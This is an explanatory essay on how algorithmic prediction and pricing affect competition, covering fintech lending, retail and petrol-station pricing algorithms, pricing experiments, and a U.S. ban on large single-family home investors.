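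Once the bank charges 11.1%, the online lender only needs to undercut it, so it can charge the safe applicants 11%, saving them just a tenth of a point. But then the bank could offer everyone 8%, win all the applicants and make a profit. Neither lender can settle on a fixed rate, so both have to vary their offers unpredictably, as bidders do in an auction where one of them knows more than the rest.

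On average, safe applicants now pay 7.8% and risky ones 9.6%. The bank can't charge risky applicants more than 11.1%, because the online lender will lend to them at that rate. Both groups pay more than they did when neither lender could tell them apart. The bank still only breaks even, so all the extra money goes to the online lender.

Real models make mistakes, so suppose the model labels 80% of applicants in each group correctly. The applicants it labels safe then default 3.6% of the time, and the others 8.4%. A bank that lends only to the others has to cover a default rate of 8.4%, instead of the 10% it would face if the model were perfect, because some of them are safe. The table shows what borrowers pay on average in each case.

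| Who has a model | Safe applicants pay | Risky applicants pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lender | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Only the online lender, 80% accurate | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the online lender, perfect | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Both lenders, the same 80% accurate model | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Both lenders, perfect | 2.0% | 11.1% |

When only one lender has a model, making it more accurate raises rates for both groups. Safe applicants benefit when the other lender gets the model too. But if both use the 80% accurate model, one safe applicant in five pays 9.2%, and shopping around doesn't help them because both lenders make the same mistake.

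The rise in rates when only one lender has a model also depends on whether the lenders were already competing. If the bank had been the only lender and charged 20%, an online lender with a model would have brought rates down.

### Catching up and pulling ahead

Hauswald and Marquez (2003), in *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition*, distinguish between two kinds of technological progress. When a bank gets better at processing information, interest rates and bank profits rise, but when information becomes cheaper or easier for other lenders to obtain, rates fall and screening borrowers becomes less profitable.

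Open banking is a policy that lets customers share their bank-account data with other companies. It can help a fintech (financial technology) lender, a company that lends online and approves loans largely by software, to catch up with a bank or overtake it. He, Huang and Zhou (2022), in *Open Banking*, model both possibilities. Good borrowers always repay and bad ones never do. Each lender runs its own check, which every good borrower passes and some bad ones fail. The lender with the better check earns an average profit, per dollar of loan applied for, of

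profit = (1 − θ) × (s − w)

where θ is the share of good borrowers, and s and w are the shares of bad borrowers that the stronger and weaker lenders catch. The weaker lender earns nothing on average. It sometimes refuses an applicant who passed its own check, because the stronger lender may already have turned that person down.

In He and colleagues' numerical illustration, about 77% of borrowers are good, rates can't exceed 36%, and the bank catches 35% of bad borrowers. If the fintech catches 25%, their formulas give good borrowers an average rate of 27.0%. If shared data lets the fintech catch 35%, the same as the bank, that rate falls to 23.9%. If it catches 45%, the rate is 24.8%, still lower than before data sharing. If it catches 90%, the rate is 27.6%, higher than before data sharing.

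Letting borrowers decide whether to share their data doesn't always protect them. Good borrowers have more to gain from an accurate check, so lenders treat a refusal to share as a bad sign. A good borrower may then share and pay more than before, because refusing would cost even more. People who refuse only because they value their privacy are also worse off. But if several fintechs have similar abilities, they compete and at least some borrowers gain.

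Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026), in *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, studied loan applications from small businesses to a large Indian fintech. Businesses that relied more on digital payments were more likely to get a loan, paid lower rates and defaulted less, after adjusting for conventional credit scores. Sharing payment records is riskier for bad borrowers because the records can reveal an owner diverting cash from the business. The study is good evidence that payment data help to predict default, but it doesn't show what happened to borrowers at other lenders.

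A very accurate entrant may also make it harder to get a loan at all. *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition* (Chu and Wei, 2024) models two banks and a fintech, and finds that good borrowers can lose access to credit when the fintech screens better than the banks. If the banks expect to receive applicants the fintech has rejected, they have reason to lend less, which hurts any good borrower the fintech has misjudged.

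### Why the better-informed lender can look cheap

Banks that specialise in an industry charge lower rates than other banks and have fewer bad loans. In *Information-Based Pricing in Specialized Lending*, Blickle, He and colleagues (2024) explain this with a model of two banks that process ordinary data equally well. Both use the ordinary data to decide whom to accept, but the specialist also uses private information to set its rate. It offers low rates to the borrowers it thinks are safest, so it wins more of them.

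A well-informed lender does not necessarily make credit cheaper. In the example where only the online lender has a perfect model, both groups of borrowers pay more than before. The online lender's loans have an average rate of 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for the bank's (if the bank makes all the risky loans), so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the model had lowered rates.

Software might reduce a specialist lender's advantage if it turned some of what only the specialist's loan officers knew into data that every lender could use. He, Huang and Parlatore (2024) find that such data help the non-specialist compete, but that measuring the usual facts more precisely often strengthens the specialist's advantage.

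### Where rejected borrowers go

*Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets* (Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner, 2026) repeats a complaint from the chief financial officer of a new bank that, when it opened, "every deadbeat in town lines up to try to borrow from you". There is evidence that this problem is real.

*The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market* (Carmichael, 2017) used data from LendingClub and Prosper, the two largest American platforms where individuals could borrow from investors online. Among borrowers with the same contract, those a competitor had rejected were twice as likely to default. Borrowers whom the competitor had offered a higher rate or a smaller loan also defaulted more often. Each platform evidently had information that the other's prices did not reflect, even though both relied heavily on data.

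Beyhaghi and colleagues studied corporate loans of over $1 million from large American banks. These banks must give the Federal Reserve their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default, so the researchers could see normally private information. In counties with about six more banks, interest rates were 0.07 percentage points higher and borrowers were riskier than their visible characteristics suggested. When there are more banks, a firm that one bank rejects can try more others, so the firms that end up with loans are riskier on average.

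Places with more banks may differ in other ways, so the study also used a 2016 rule change that made the largest banks cut back their lending. Interest rates and estimated default risk then fell where those banks had been most active. A cut in supply would ordinarily raise rates, so the fall supports the study's explanation. The effect is small compared with the average rate, which was about 1.5 points above the banks' benchmark. The evidence also comes from loans to companies, which have no common credit score.

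*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1997) points out that credit scores every lender can see should reduce adverse selection. If two lenders use the same score, neither learns much from the other's rejection of a borrower. Algorithms therefore don't always make adverse selection worse, because a shared score removes some of the advantage that one lender gets from a private model.

Competition can also lead lenders to spend less on predicting default. Suppose a screening system costs $1 million a year and saves $50 per loan by avoiding defaults. It pays for itself at a lender with 30,000 loans, but not if new rivals reduce that to 15,000. Yannelis and Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*, argue that more competition can raise interest rates for this reason, and support this with data on car loans to borrowers with poor credit. An algorithmic lender that takes customers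 from many small lenders could leave those lenders less able to screen their remaining customers.

### Who gains when every lender upgrades?

A more accurate model lowers some borrowers' predicted risk and raises others', because the average default rate stays the same. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied which American mortgage borrowers would fall into each group. They predicted default with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, then used an economic model of lending to calculate the resulting interest rates.

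Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. Differences in interest rates grew both between and within racial groups. Most of the change came from the software's greater flexibility in relating permitted facts to default. For example, a flexible model might assign a much higher risk to a low income when the deposit is also small. Another possible reason was that the software could work out a borrower's race, which it wasn't given, from other facts, but this would account for less of the change.

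This seems to contradict Raymond's finding that algorithmic investors reduced the race penalty in house prices, but in housing the models competed with human judgment. Fuster and colleagues replaced one statistical model with another, so there was no human prejudice to correct. Their result also comes from a simulation in which lenders adopt the new technology together, so it can't show what happens when one lender predicts default better than its rivals.

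Better software may not help people whose records contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million Americans to property records and demographic data. They measured how well a widely used credit score ranked people who later defaulted as riskier than people who didn't. The score was 7% to 9% less accurate by this measure for minority and low-income mortgage applicants.

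A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, which makes accuracy hard to measure. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans, such as car loans. They also used the timing of government exams that assess how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more just before an exam, so some applicants get mortgages they would normally have been refused, and their later defaults show how risky such applicants are.

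Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy, and neither did advanced machine learning with hundreds of variables. About half of the gap came from differences in the data, such as few past loans or a short credit history. In the two-group example, a safe applicant with an almost empty file would still pay close to the average rate of 6.4%, even if a lender using the model could offer 2% to a safe applicant with a full file.

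Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to creditworthy people whom lenders now reject. Imprecise scores can also persist, because people who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one.

### Whom do fintech lenders attract?

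Di Maggio and Yao (2020), in *Fintech Borrowers*, found that fintechs entering a state began with riskier borrowers and moved on to safer ones later. They used records from a large American credit bureau to follow unsecured personal loans, which have no house or car as security. If fintechs simply picked out the safest borrowers, as the online lender does in the example, we would expect them to start with people who have good credit scores.

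Fintechs charged people with low scores about 3 percentage points more than traditional lenders did, and people with high scores about 1.5 points less. For people with little credit history, the difference was more than 5 points. This resembles the example, in which better prediction pushes the two groups' rates apart, but people with low scores may instead have paid more for speed, or because no bank would lend to them.

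Fintech borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to default within 15 months than similar people in the same zip code who borrowed from traditional lenders. That difference is large compared with the average default rate of 1.4%. Facts in the credit report explained most of the variation in the interest rates fintechs charged, so Di Maggio and Yao suggest that fintechs missed things a loan officer would have noticed.

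Yet a lender can predict default well and still choose risky customers, as long as it charges them enough. Fintechs' interest rates were at least 20% more strongly correlated with later defaults than traditional lenders' rates, so fintechs seem to have known which loans were risky. Part of the problem arose after the loans were made. Many people apparently borrowed to pay off expensive credit cards, but their total debt rose more than that of similar borrowers, and they were more likely to buy a car.

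*Fintech lenders and borrowers screening* found a different pattern in standard American mortgages from 2012 to 2022. Fintechs' customers had lower credit scores than banks' customers but repaid better, especially when refinancing. This is more direct evidence of good screening. The finding may not apply to personal loans, where the lender has no house to claim if the borrower stops paying.

A lender can enter the market without being better at judging borrowers. Vives and Ye, in *Fintech Entry, Lending Market Competition, and Welfare*, show in a theoretical model that fintechs can succeed with worse monitoring of borrowers if they price more flexibly. Their borrowers would then default more than similar bank customers, which is what Di Maggio and Yao found.

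### What happened to Brazil's banks?

Brazil is a good place to study how banks respond, because fintechs there are large. Xu (2026), in *Fintech Competition and Banks' Shrinking Margins in Brazil*, reports that non-bank credit companies have about a quarter of the credit-card market. Xu also counts digital banks as fintechs, including Nubank, which had 100 million customers in Brazil by the end of 2024.

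Fintechs grew fastest in credit cards and unsecured personal loans, so banks that had specialised in those loans faced more competition. Xu measured each bank's exposure as

exposure(i, t) = Σ share(i, n) × fintech(n, t)

Here share(i, n) is the fraction of bank i's lending in loan type n before fintechs became important, and fintech(n, t) is the fintechs' share of that loan type in year t. For example, a bank with 60% of its loans in a type where fintechs have a 25% share, and 40% in a type where they have 5%, has an exposure of 17%. Because the measure uses each bank's earlier mix of loans, a bank's response to the fintechs doesn't change its measured exposure.

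A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced banks' average lending rate by 3.7 percentage points and their net interest margin (roughly the gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay for funds) by 1.3 points. Xu estimates that fintech competition lowered average lending rates by 2.7 points between 2018 and 2024. The banks lost customers, especially in unsecured lending, but kept up their total lending by making larger loans to each remaining customer.

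Xu found no detectable change in banks' bad-loan rates or in the money they set aside for expected losses, which suggests that fintechs did not take the safe customers and leave banks with the risky ones. The number of people with loans in Brazil rose from 75 million in 2018 to 115 million in 2023, mostly because fintechs brought in new customers. Brazilian banks had also been charging about 30 percentage points more than their funding costs, so a new competitor had plenty of room to lower rates even without a better model.

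The average rate may have fallen by more than a typical borrower saved. Several large banks began offering mortgage customers loans secured on the customers' homes. These loans usually have lower rates than unsecured ones, so a bank that makes more of them can lower its average rate without cutting the rate on any loan. In a theoretical paper, *Collateral, Information and Welfare*, Dosis and Lashkarbolookie (2025) argue that banks may respond to better-informed fintechs by offering more loans that require costly collateral. A customer who accepts one may get a lower rate but could lose their home if they default.

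Competition has not made Brazil's large banks unprofitable either. bne IntelliNews' *Brazil's banks feast on 14% rates as Nubank storms the gates* reported in August 2026 that they were earning more than ever. This is consistent with Xu, whose estimates compare the banks' performance with what it would have been without the fintechs. High interest rates across the economy can raise profits by more than competition reduces them.

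### Was it the prediction?

Neither of these studies of fintechs' customers and rivals isolates the effect of better prediction, because the researchers didn't define fintechs by how well they predict default. Di Maggio and Yao counted lenders as fintechs if they were recently founded, operated only online, took no deposits and were outside the main bank regulators' supervision. Xu selected about 195 companies by their regulatory category. A company with an ordinary credit score and a good app could meet either definition, and a traditional bank with an excellent machine-learning model would count as its non-fintech rival.

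Brazil's rules gave some fintechs a separate advantage. Before 2022, payment companies needed capital equal to only 2% of their transactions over the previous year. From January 2023 to 2025, the central bank gradually raised the requirements for large groups run by payment companies to match those for banks of similar size. A study could use this change to measure how much the lighter rules had helped. Lighter regulation would be a poor explanation for the affected groups' success if they kept winning customers at the same pace while similar companies outside the new rules did no better.

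American banks that work with fintechs also help separate the effect of better prediction from that of lighter regulation, because a bank remains under bank regulation when it adopts a partner's technology. *Fintech Innovations in Banking* (2025) found that such partnerships let banks offer larger credit-card limits and cheaper mortgages to some customers with below-prime credit, while defaults in that group fell on average. Lighter rules can't easily explain this, which suggests that better data or models can improve a bank's lending. But banks chose whether to find a partner, and those that did may have been improving anyway. A partner can also make applications faster, which might attract better customers even if the bank's predictions stayed the same.

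## Do sellers who set prices by hand follow rivals that use algorithms?

Retailers use algorithms to set prices, often in response to a rival's price. In theory, a seller who still sets prices by hand can charge more and earn more when a rival adopts such an algorithm. The evidence is mixed. In German towns with two petrol stations, profit margins rose only where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. In a laboratory experiment, people who set prices by hand earned more than rivals who delegated pricing to an algorithm, but prices were lower than in markets without algorithms.

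Some pricing algorithms are models trained on data. Others are fixed rules, such as always setting a price $3 below a rival's, the example in Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* A shop that uses only such a rule isn't an algorithmic firm in the strict sense, because the rule doesn't predict anything. But the rule can still affect prices if it responds quickly and the rival knows this.

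### Why a slower shop might raise its price

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show how prices can rise without any agreement between sellers. Their two-firm example works as follows, with the numbers converted into dollars. Two shops sell the same medicine, which costs them $10 a pack. Some customers prefer one shop and some the other, so a small price difference moves only a few of them:

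weekly sales = 100 − 10 × (own price − rival's price)

If both shops set their prices once a week, at the same time, each charges $20 and makes $1,000. Neither gains by raising its price to $21, because it would then sell 90 packs at a profit of $11 each and make only $990.

Now suppose one shop installs software that immediately responds to the other shop's price by setting its own most profitable price, which is $10 plus half the other shop's price. If the slower shop raises its price to $21, the faster one goes up to $20.50. The slower shop then loses 5 sales instead of 10, and its profit rises to $1,045. Its profit keeps rising with further increases until it charges $25 and the faster shop charges $22.50.

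The slower shop makes $1,125 when it charges $25 and the faster shop charges $22.50. If the faster shop kept its price there, the slower shop could make about $1,266 by charging $21.25. But the faster shop's software would respond by cutting its price to about $20.63, and the slower shop would make only $1,055.

| When the faster shop can respond | Slower shop's price | Faster shop's price | Slower shop's profit | Faster shop's profit |
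|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not until the next week | $20.00 | $20.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Halfway through the week | $22.00 | $21.00 | $1,080 | $1,210 |
| Immediately | $25.00 | $22.50 | $1,125 | $1,563 |

Customers buy 200 packs a week in every case, but they pay $4,000 in the first row and about $4,690 in the last. All of the extra money goes to the shops. A shopkeeper who competes with a pricing algorithm can charge more, unlike a household in the housing market, which pays more when it bids against an algorithmic firm. Buyers pay more in both markets, but a higher house price may correct a mistake if people had undervalued the house. The shops' higher prices only widen the gap between price and cost.

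The slower shop may have a reason to stay slow. If it could also reprice halfway through the week, both shops would go back to charging $20, and it would lose $80 a week. But if both shops commit to suitable pricing rules that respond to each other's prices, both could charge $25, the same as if one company owned them.

These results depend on the faster shop sticking to its rule, but a manager may be able to override the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites Leisten (2024) as one of the few theoretical models that include such oversight. In the two-shop example, the power to override makes no difference, because the software already chooses the most profitable reply. It would matter if the software matched the slower shop's price instead. When both shops charge $25, each makes $1,500, but the faster shop's manager could make $1,563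 by cutting the price to $22.50 until the slower shop can respond. If the slower shop expects this, it has less reason to charge $25.

### Fast and slow online retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They don't say which retailer is which. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days.

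The slower retailers also charged more for identical products. The daily retailer's prices were about 10% higher than the fastest retailer's, and the weekly retailers' prices were about 28% and 33% higher. This fits the example, in which the slower shop always charges more. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for the gap, but they couldn't rule out differences in customers. The weekly retailers' customers may have cared less about price.

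They also fitted their model to the data and calculated that average prices were 5% higher, and profits 10% higher, than if all five retailers had set prices simultaneously. This estimate of the effect's size assumes the theory is right, so it doesn't test the theory. The weekly retailers were also large companies that seem to have updated their prices by computer, so their behavior is only a rough guide to what a shopkeeper who sets prices by hand would do.

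### One petrol station or both?

Germany's petrol stations allow a more direct comparison, because some had a single competitor and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in markets with two or three stations, margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) rose only if all of the stations adopted the software.

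Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, list four measures: how often prices changed in a day, how fast the station responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly from the summer of 2017.

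Stations with better managers might be more likely to adopt the software and also earn more without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help pay for new technology. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all had adopted than if none had. MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, gives the latter increase as 30%.

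A draft by Assad and colleagues (2021) looks at markets with two stations, though it identifies adopters slightly differently. Where both stations adopted pricing software, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 40-litre tank. Where only one did, average margins and prices didn't change, so the station that still set its prices by hand had no detectable gain from its neighbour's software.

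Brown and MacKay's theory could still be right, because the difference in speed between the stations may have been too small to matter. German stations have to report price changes in real time, and drivers can see them on apps, so someone setting prices by hand can also follow a rival's price. The method for finding adopters could also have misclassified some stations, which would make a small effect harder to detect.

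The software seems to have raised prices in a way that required both stations to use it. Where both had adopted it, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted it. The draft suggests that the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable when the rival always follows. If only one station has the software, its owner can't count on the other station to respond in the same way.

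German petrol stations can now raise prices only once a day, at noon, according to *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026). The earlier results may therefore be a poor guide to how software affects prices there today.

### When people can choose to delegate

Researchers can avoid guessing who uses an algorithm by running experiments. Normann and colleagues report that earlier experiments, including Normann and Sternberg (2023) and Werner (2024), showed that algorithms can raise prices in markets with human participants. The researchers decided who would use an algorithm in those experiments, whereas Normann and colleagues let the participants choose.

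In the experiment, 300 people played as sellers in two-seller markets with 60 simulated customers. Each customer would pay up to 4 points and bought from the cheaper seller. If the prices were equal, the sellers split the customers. Each pair played many rounds without knowing when the game would end, and everyone played five games with changing partners. A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and the rest could ask for its advice but were free to ignore it.

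The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It charged 4 as long as the other seller did. If the other seller undercut it, it charged 1 until both had charged 1 in the same round, then went back to 4. Participants knew about its past results and had practised against it.

The table shows average results over all five games. The prices paid in the last three rows are calculated from the sellers' combined profits, and the profit in the first row is calculated from the price.

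| Market | Profit per round, pricing by hand | Profit per round, delegating | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | About 83 | – | 2.8 |
| Available, neither seller delegated | 50 | – | 1.7 |
| Available, one seller delegated | 95 | 57 | 2.5 |
| Available, both sellers delegated | – | 120 | 4.0 |

People who priced by hand against an algorithm earned 95 points a round, much more than the rival who had delegated pricing to it and more than sellers in markets where no algorithm was available. Customers paid slightly less than in those markets, so the extra profit came from the other seller. In the two-shop example, by contrast, both sellers gain at customers' expense.

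Many of the people who priced by hand took advantage of the algorithm by undercutting it. They charged 3 while it charged 4, which won them all 60 customers and 180 points. In the next round both charged 1 and earned 30 points each. The algorithm then went back to 4, and they could undercut it again. This pattern earns them an average of 105 points a round, while the seller who delegated pricing to the algorithm gets 15.

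People who priced by hand against the algorithm would have earned 120 by charging 4 in every round, but only about a quarter of them consistently kept their price at 4. In 44 of the 127 mixed markets, Normann and colleagues found participants who earned less than 120, and they think these participants knowingly gave up profit to do better than the other seller.

Sellers delegated less often in later games, perhaps because some had lost money by doing so. In the first game, prices averaged 3.2 where people could delegate and 2.5 where no algorithm was available. By the last game, the average had fallen to 2.7 where people could delegate and risen to 3.1 where they could not. People without an algorithm had gradually learned to keep prices high, and the option to delegate seems to have hindered this learning.

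Prices were even lower, at about 2.2, in the last game, where people could override the algorithm's advice. More participants used the algorithm, but they often ignored its advice. After a price cut, it advised charging 1 until both sellers had done so. Participants often charged more than that, which only prolonged the advice to charge 1. In markets where one seller took advice, these episodes lasted about three rounds on average, although one round would have been enough.

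### Why undercutting paid off in the laboratory

In the laboratory, the products were identical, so a seller who charged one point less won every customer for a whole round before the algorithm could respond. In the two-shop example, a $1 price cut wins only 10 customers, and the rival's software immediately wins half of them back. Sellers who set prices by hand should therefore be more willing to follow a rival's high price when customers have some loyalty to each shop and the rival's software responds quickly. A real shop may also care less about beating its rival than a student in an experiment does, though a manager who wants market share might behave much like the student.

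Knowing the algorithm's rule can support high prices or undermine them. The slower shop in the example charges $25 because it knows that a price cut would fail. Participants in the experiment knew that the algorithm would stop retaliating after one round, so they could plan when to undercut it. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had groups of three choose how much to produce, without telling them that some of the advice was biased. Groups whose advice was biased towards low output kept producing less than the competitive amount, which raised prices. All three sellers in these groups received advice, so the experiment doesn't show how a seller without it would have responded.

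Sellers also have less opportunity to exploit a rival's pricing rule if they have to commit to one of their own. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), every participant designed a pricing rule on a dashboard like those that online sellers use, and could not change it during the 50 periods in which it competed with another participant's rule.

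Hillenbrand and colleagues added features to the dashboard, including warnings about price wars, ready-made rules and advice from a language model. Most of these features raised prices, mainly because participants chose higher starting prices and rules that were slower to undercut the rival. The average price was highest when the dashboard offered a tit-for-tat rule, which responds in kind to what the rival does. Advice from a language model didn't raise prices any further.

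They also ran markets in which language models designed the rules themselves. Models that reason before answering reached substantially higher prices than people did, often by choosing tit-for-tat. Other models more often chose to undercut and ended up with low prices. A shopkeeper competing with a seller that uses a language model could therefore face either kind of rule. These markets had no sellers who set prices by hand, so they can't show how the shopkeeper would respond.

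## Who gains, who loses, and what would a purchase ban change?

When a rival bid raises the price of a house by $6,000, the seller gains what the buyer loses. Competition from algorithmic investors therefore helped people who already owned homes, especially minority owners, and hurt people trying to buy their first. Renters may also have gained, because large landlords add to the number of houses for rent. From January 7, 2027, a new U.S. law will bar companies that control 350 or more single-family homes from buying more, with many exceptions. The law will probably do little to lower prices nationally, and it could bring back part of the race penalty.

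### What owners gained

Owners benefit from a higher price only if they sell the house or borrow against it. Suppose a family sells a $200,000 house for 3% more and moves to a $300,000 house nearby that has also risen by 3%. It receives an extra $6,000 but pays an extra $9,000, so the move costs it $3,000 more. People who move somewhere cheaper or inherit a house they don't need gain the most.

The prices of minority owners' homes rose by about 5%, compared with 2% for White owners. According to Raymond, the 5% gain amounts to 38% of the wealth of the median Black household and 25% for the median Hispanic household. On a house at the average price of $207,000, a 5% rise is about $10,000, so the 38% figure implies that the median Black household has roughly $27,000 in wealth.

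The median covers all Black households, including those that own no home and gained nothing, so the 38% figure does not mean that a typical Black household became 38% richer. Suppose three households rent and have wealth of $1,000, $8,000 and $27,000, while two own homes and have $120,000 and $250,000. If each home rises in value by $10,000, that gain equals 37% of the median wealth, but the median household rents and gains nothing. The two owners become 8% and 4% richer. The percentage is so large mainly because the median household has so little wealth.

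### What buyers lost

First-time buyers have no house to sell, so they pay the whole price increase, about $6,000 on an average house. They may also lose the house to an investor. The researcher Stephen Billings says in CU Boulder's *How institutional investors are reshaping American neighborhoods* (2025) that institutional investors increasingly buy suburban starter homes, many of which had been a path to ownership for Black families. The competition that raised prices for Black sellers may therefore have made it harder for Black renters to become owners.

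Human investors lost part of the discount they had been getting on minority-owned homes. But those who already owned rental houses could sell them for more, and many small landlords seem to have done so.

### What happened to renters

*The Impact of Institutional Investors on Homeownership and Neighborhood Access* (Coven, 2024) estimates how large landlords affected homeownership, prices and rents. The November 2024 version uses a structural model, which is a set of equations describing how households, landlords and builders behave. The model is fitted to real data. Coven used it to simulate three large investors entering the housing market in 2012 and calculated the results for Georgia.

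In Coven's model, for every 100 houses the large investors bought, builders put up 35 new ones and small landlords sold 42. The number of homes left for owner-occupiers therefore fell by 23, and the number of rental houses rose by 58 (the 100 bought minus the 42 sold). The loss to households is about a quarter of the one-for-one loss that Raymond's purchase counts for algorithmic investors might suggest.

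The extra supply lowered rents by 0.7 percentage points for each percentage point of the rental stock that the large investors owned. A landlord that owns many of the houses in an area could hold some back to push rents up. Coven allowed for this and found that large landlords' lower running costs had a bigger effect on rents. Large landlords get bulk discounts and can add houses without their cost per house rising, while a small landlord who expands usually has to pay for a manager and a mortgage.

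The investors caused 21% of the rise in house prices in the 10% of Georgia's areas where they bought most heavily. If prices there rose by 50%, for example, the investors would have caused about 10 percentage points of that rise. Elsewhere, almost all of the increase would have happened anyway, because the investors had picked places that were likely to grow.

Other research differs somewhat. *Single-Family REITs and Local Housing Markets* (Giacoletti et al., 2025) studied real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pass most of their profits to shareholders. It found that growth in these landlords modestly raised prices and increased the supply of housing, but that individual ownership rose at a similar rate and mortgage approval rates didn't change. *Institutional Investors and Single-Family Housing* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, also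 cites evidence that large landlords can use market power to raise rents. Coven's estimate that renters gained is therefore less certain than the finding that prices rose.

Renters can also live in places where they couldn't afford to buy. An economist named Chang found that tenants of the new rental houses tended to have lower incomes than the previous owners and were more likely to be young and nonwhite (Michigan Public, 2025). This reduced segregation. But the Congressional Research Service notes that several studies found larger landlords more likely to file eviction notices, so tenants who pay lower rent may also face a higher risk of eviction.

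The benefits to renters come from large landlords' low costs, not from better prediction. A company that chose its houses by human judgment could provide the same benefits if it found a way to manage thousands of scattered houses cheaply.

### How much do large investors own?

Large investors own between 3% and 5% of the single-family homes that Americans rent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Owner-occupiers live in about 84% of all occupied single-family homes, so large investors own less than 1% of the total, rented and owner-occupied. Pinto and Peter (2026) put the share owned by investors with at least 350 homes at 0.65% in *Senate Investor Ban to Cut Supply and Hurt Low-Income Families*. They oppose the ban, but their figure is consistent with the others.

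Ownership is much more concentrated locally. Large investors own about 25% of single-family rentals in the Atlanta area. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted the homes owned by companies that each own at least 5,000 in six other metropolitan areas.

| Metropolitan area | Homes owned in 2018 | Homes owned in 2024 | Share of single-family rentals, 2024 | Share of all single-family homes, 2024 |
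|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 11,530 | 32,010 | 13% | 2% |
| Dallas | 13,960 | 29,980 | 9% | 1% |
| Jacksonville | 6,090 | 17,730 | 22% | 3% |
| Nashville | 5,630 | 13,810 | 13% | 2% |
| Cincinnati | 3,950 | 6,970 | 8% | About 1% |
| Seattle | 4,500 | 6,310 | 4% | Under 1% |

Most of the growth came before 2024. That year, GAO's ownership counts fell only in Cincinnati and Seattle and rose slightly in the other four areas, although its text says ownership fell in all six. Growth had therefore begun to slow well before the ban, so comparing purchases in 2025 and 2027 could easily overstate the law's effect.

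### What the law forbids

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on July 11, 2026, after President Trump took no action on it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Its section on investors, codified as *Homes are for people, not corporations*, applies to for-profit companies that own, rent or manage single-family homes and control at least 350 of them. Control includes managing the homes or holding more than 25% of a class of shares in the company that owns them, unless the shareholder is passive. A landlord therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing its houses among subsidiaries.

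These companies may keep the houses they already own. If they break the ban on new purchases, they face a penalty of up to $1 million or three times the price of the house, whichever is greater. The ban expires after 15 years.

The ban has extensive exceptions. Large investors can still build houses to rent and buy houses from one another. They can also buy a house whose structure or core systems fail the local building code, as long as they spend at least 15% of the purchase price on improvements. Until January 2029, they can buy from investors too small for the ban to cover.

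Another exception could be very broad. It allows purchases under a "program to boost homeownership" that reports rent payments to credit agencies for tenants who agree, and provides a right of first refusal and a 30-day "first look" period. Financial help for tenants who want to buy is optional. If a program with only the required features qualifies, a large landlord could keep buying ordinary houses much as before.

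The Treasury proposed detailed regulations on October 22, 2026. They include safe harbours for programs that build or renovate houses to rent, according to Newsroom America (2026). A company that meets a safe harbour's conditions counts as complying. The Treasury acknowledged that companies had little time to prepare and said it planned to write the rules in phases, according to *美国财政部拟新规 禁止大型机构投资者继续购买独栋住宅* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. The Act doesn't let the Treasury change the 350-home threshold or alter the exceptions in ways that would leave fewer homes for households to buy.

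### A test of size

The Act doesn't mention algorithms. Its ban would have applied to Redbrick, which owned 1,000 houses and relied on people to evaluate them, but it doesn't apply to a company with 300 houses and an excellent valuation model.

The ban will cover most of the large landlords that use models. The algorithmic investors in Raymond's study bought an average of 454 houses a year each, so a typical one would pass the threshold within a year. But the ban doesn't affect investors with fewer than 100 properties, who made roughly four-fifths of investor purchases in December 2025, according to figures from the data company Cotality cited by the Congressional Research Service. Investors of all sizes bought about 30% of single-family homes that month.

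The Act doesn't mention iBuyers either, but they can probably continue buying houses. A large investor may buy a house to renovate and sell, provided it doesn't rent the house out in the meantime. The U.S. Code sets no minimum amount of work for this exception, so it's unclear whether painting alone would count. An iBuyer that resold houses without doing any work on them might not qualify. Houses bought under an exception after July 11, 2026 don't count towards the 350-house threshold, so an iBuyer that renovates everything it buys could eventually fall below it.

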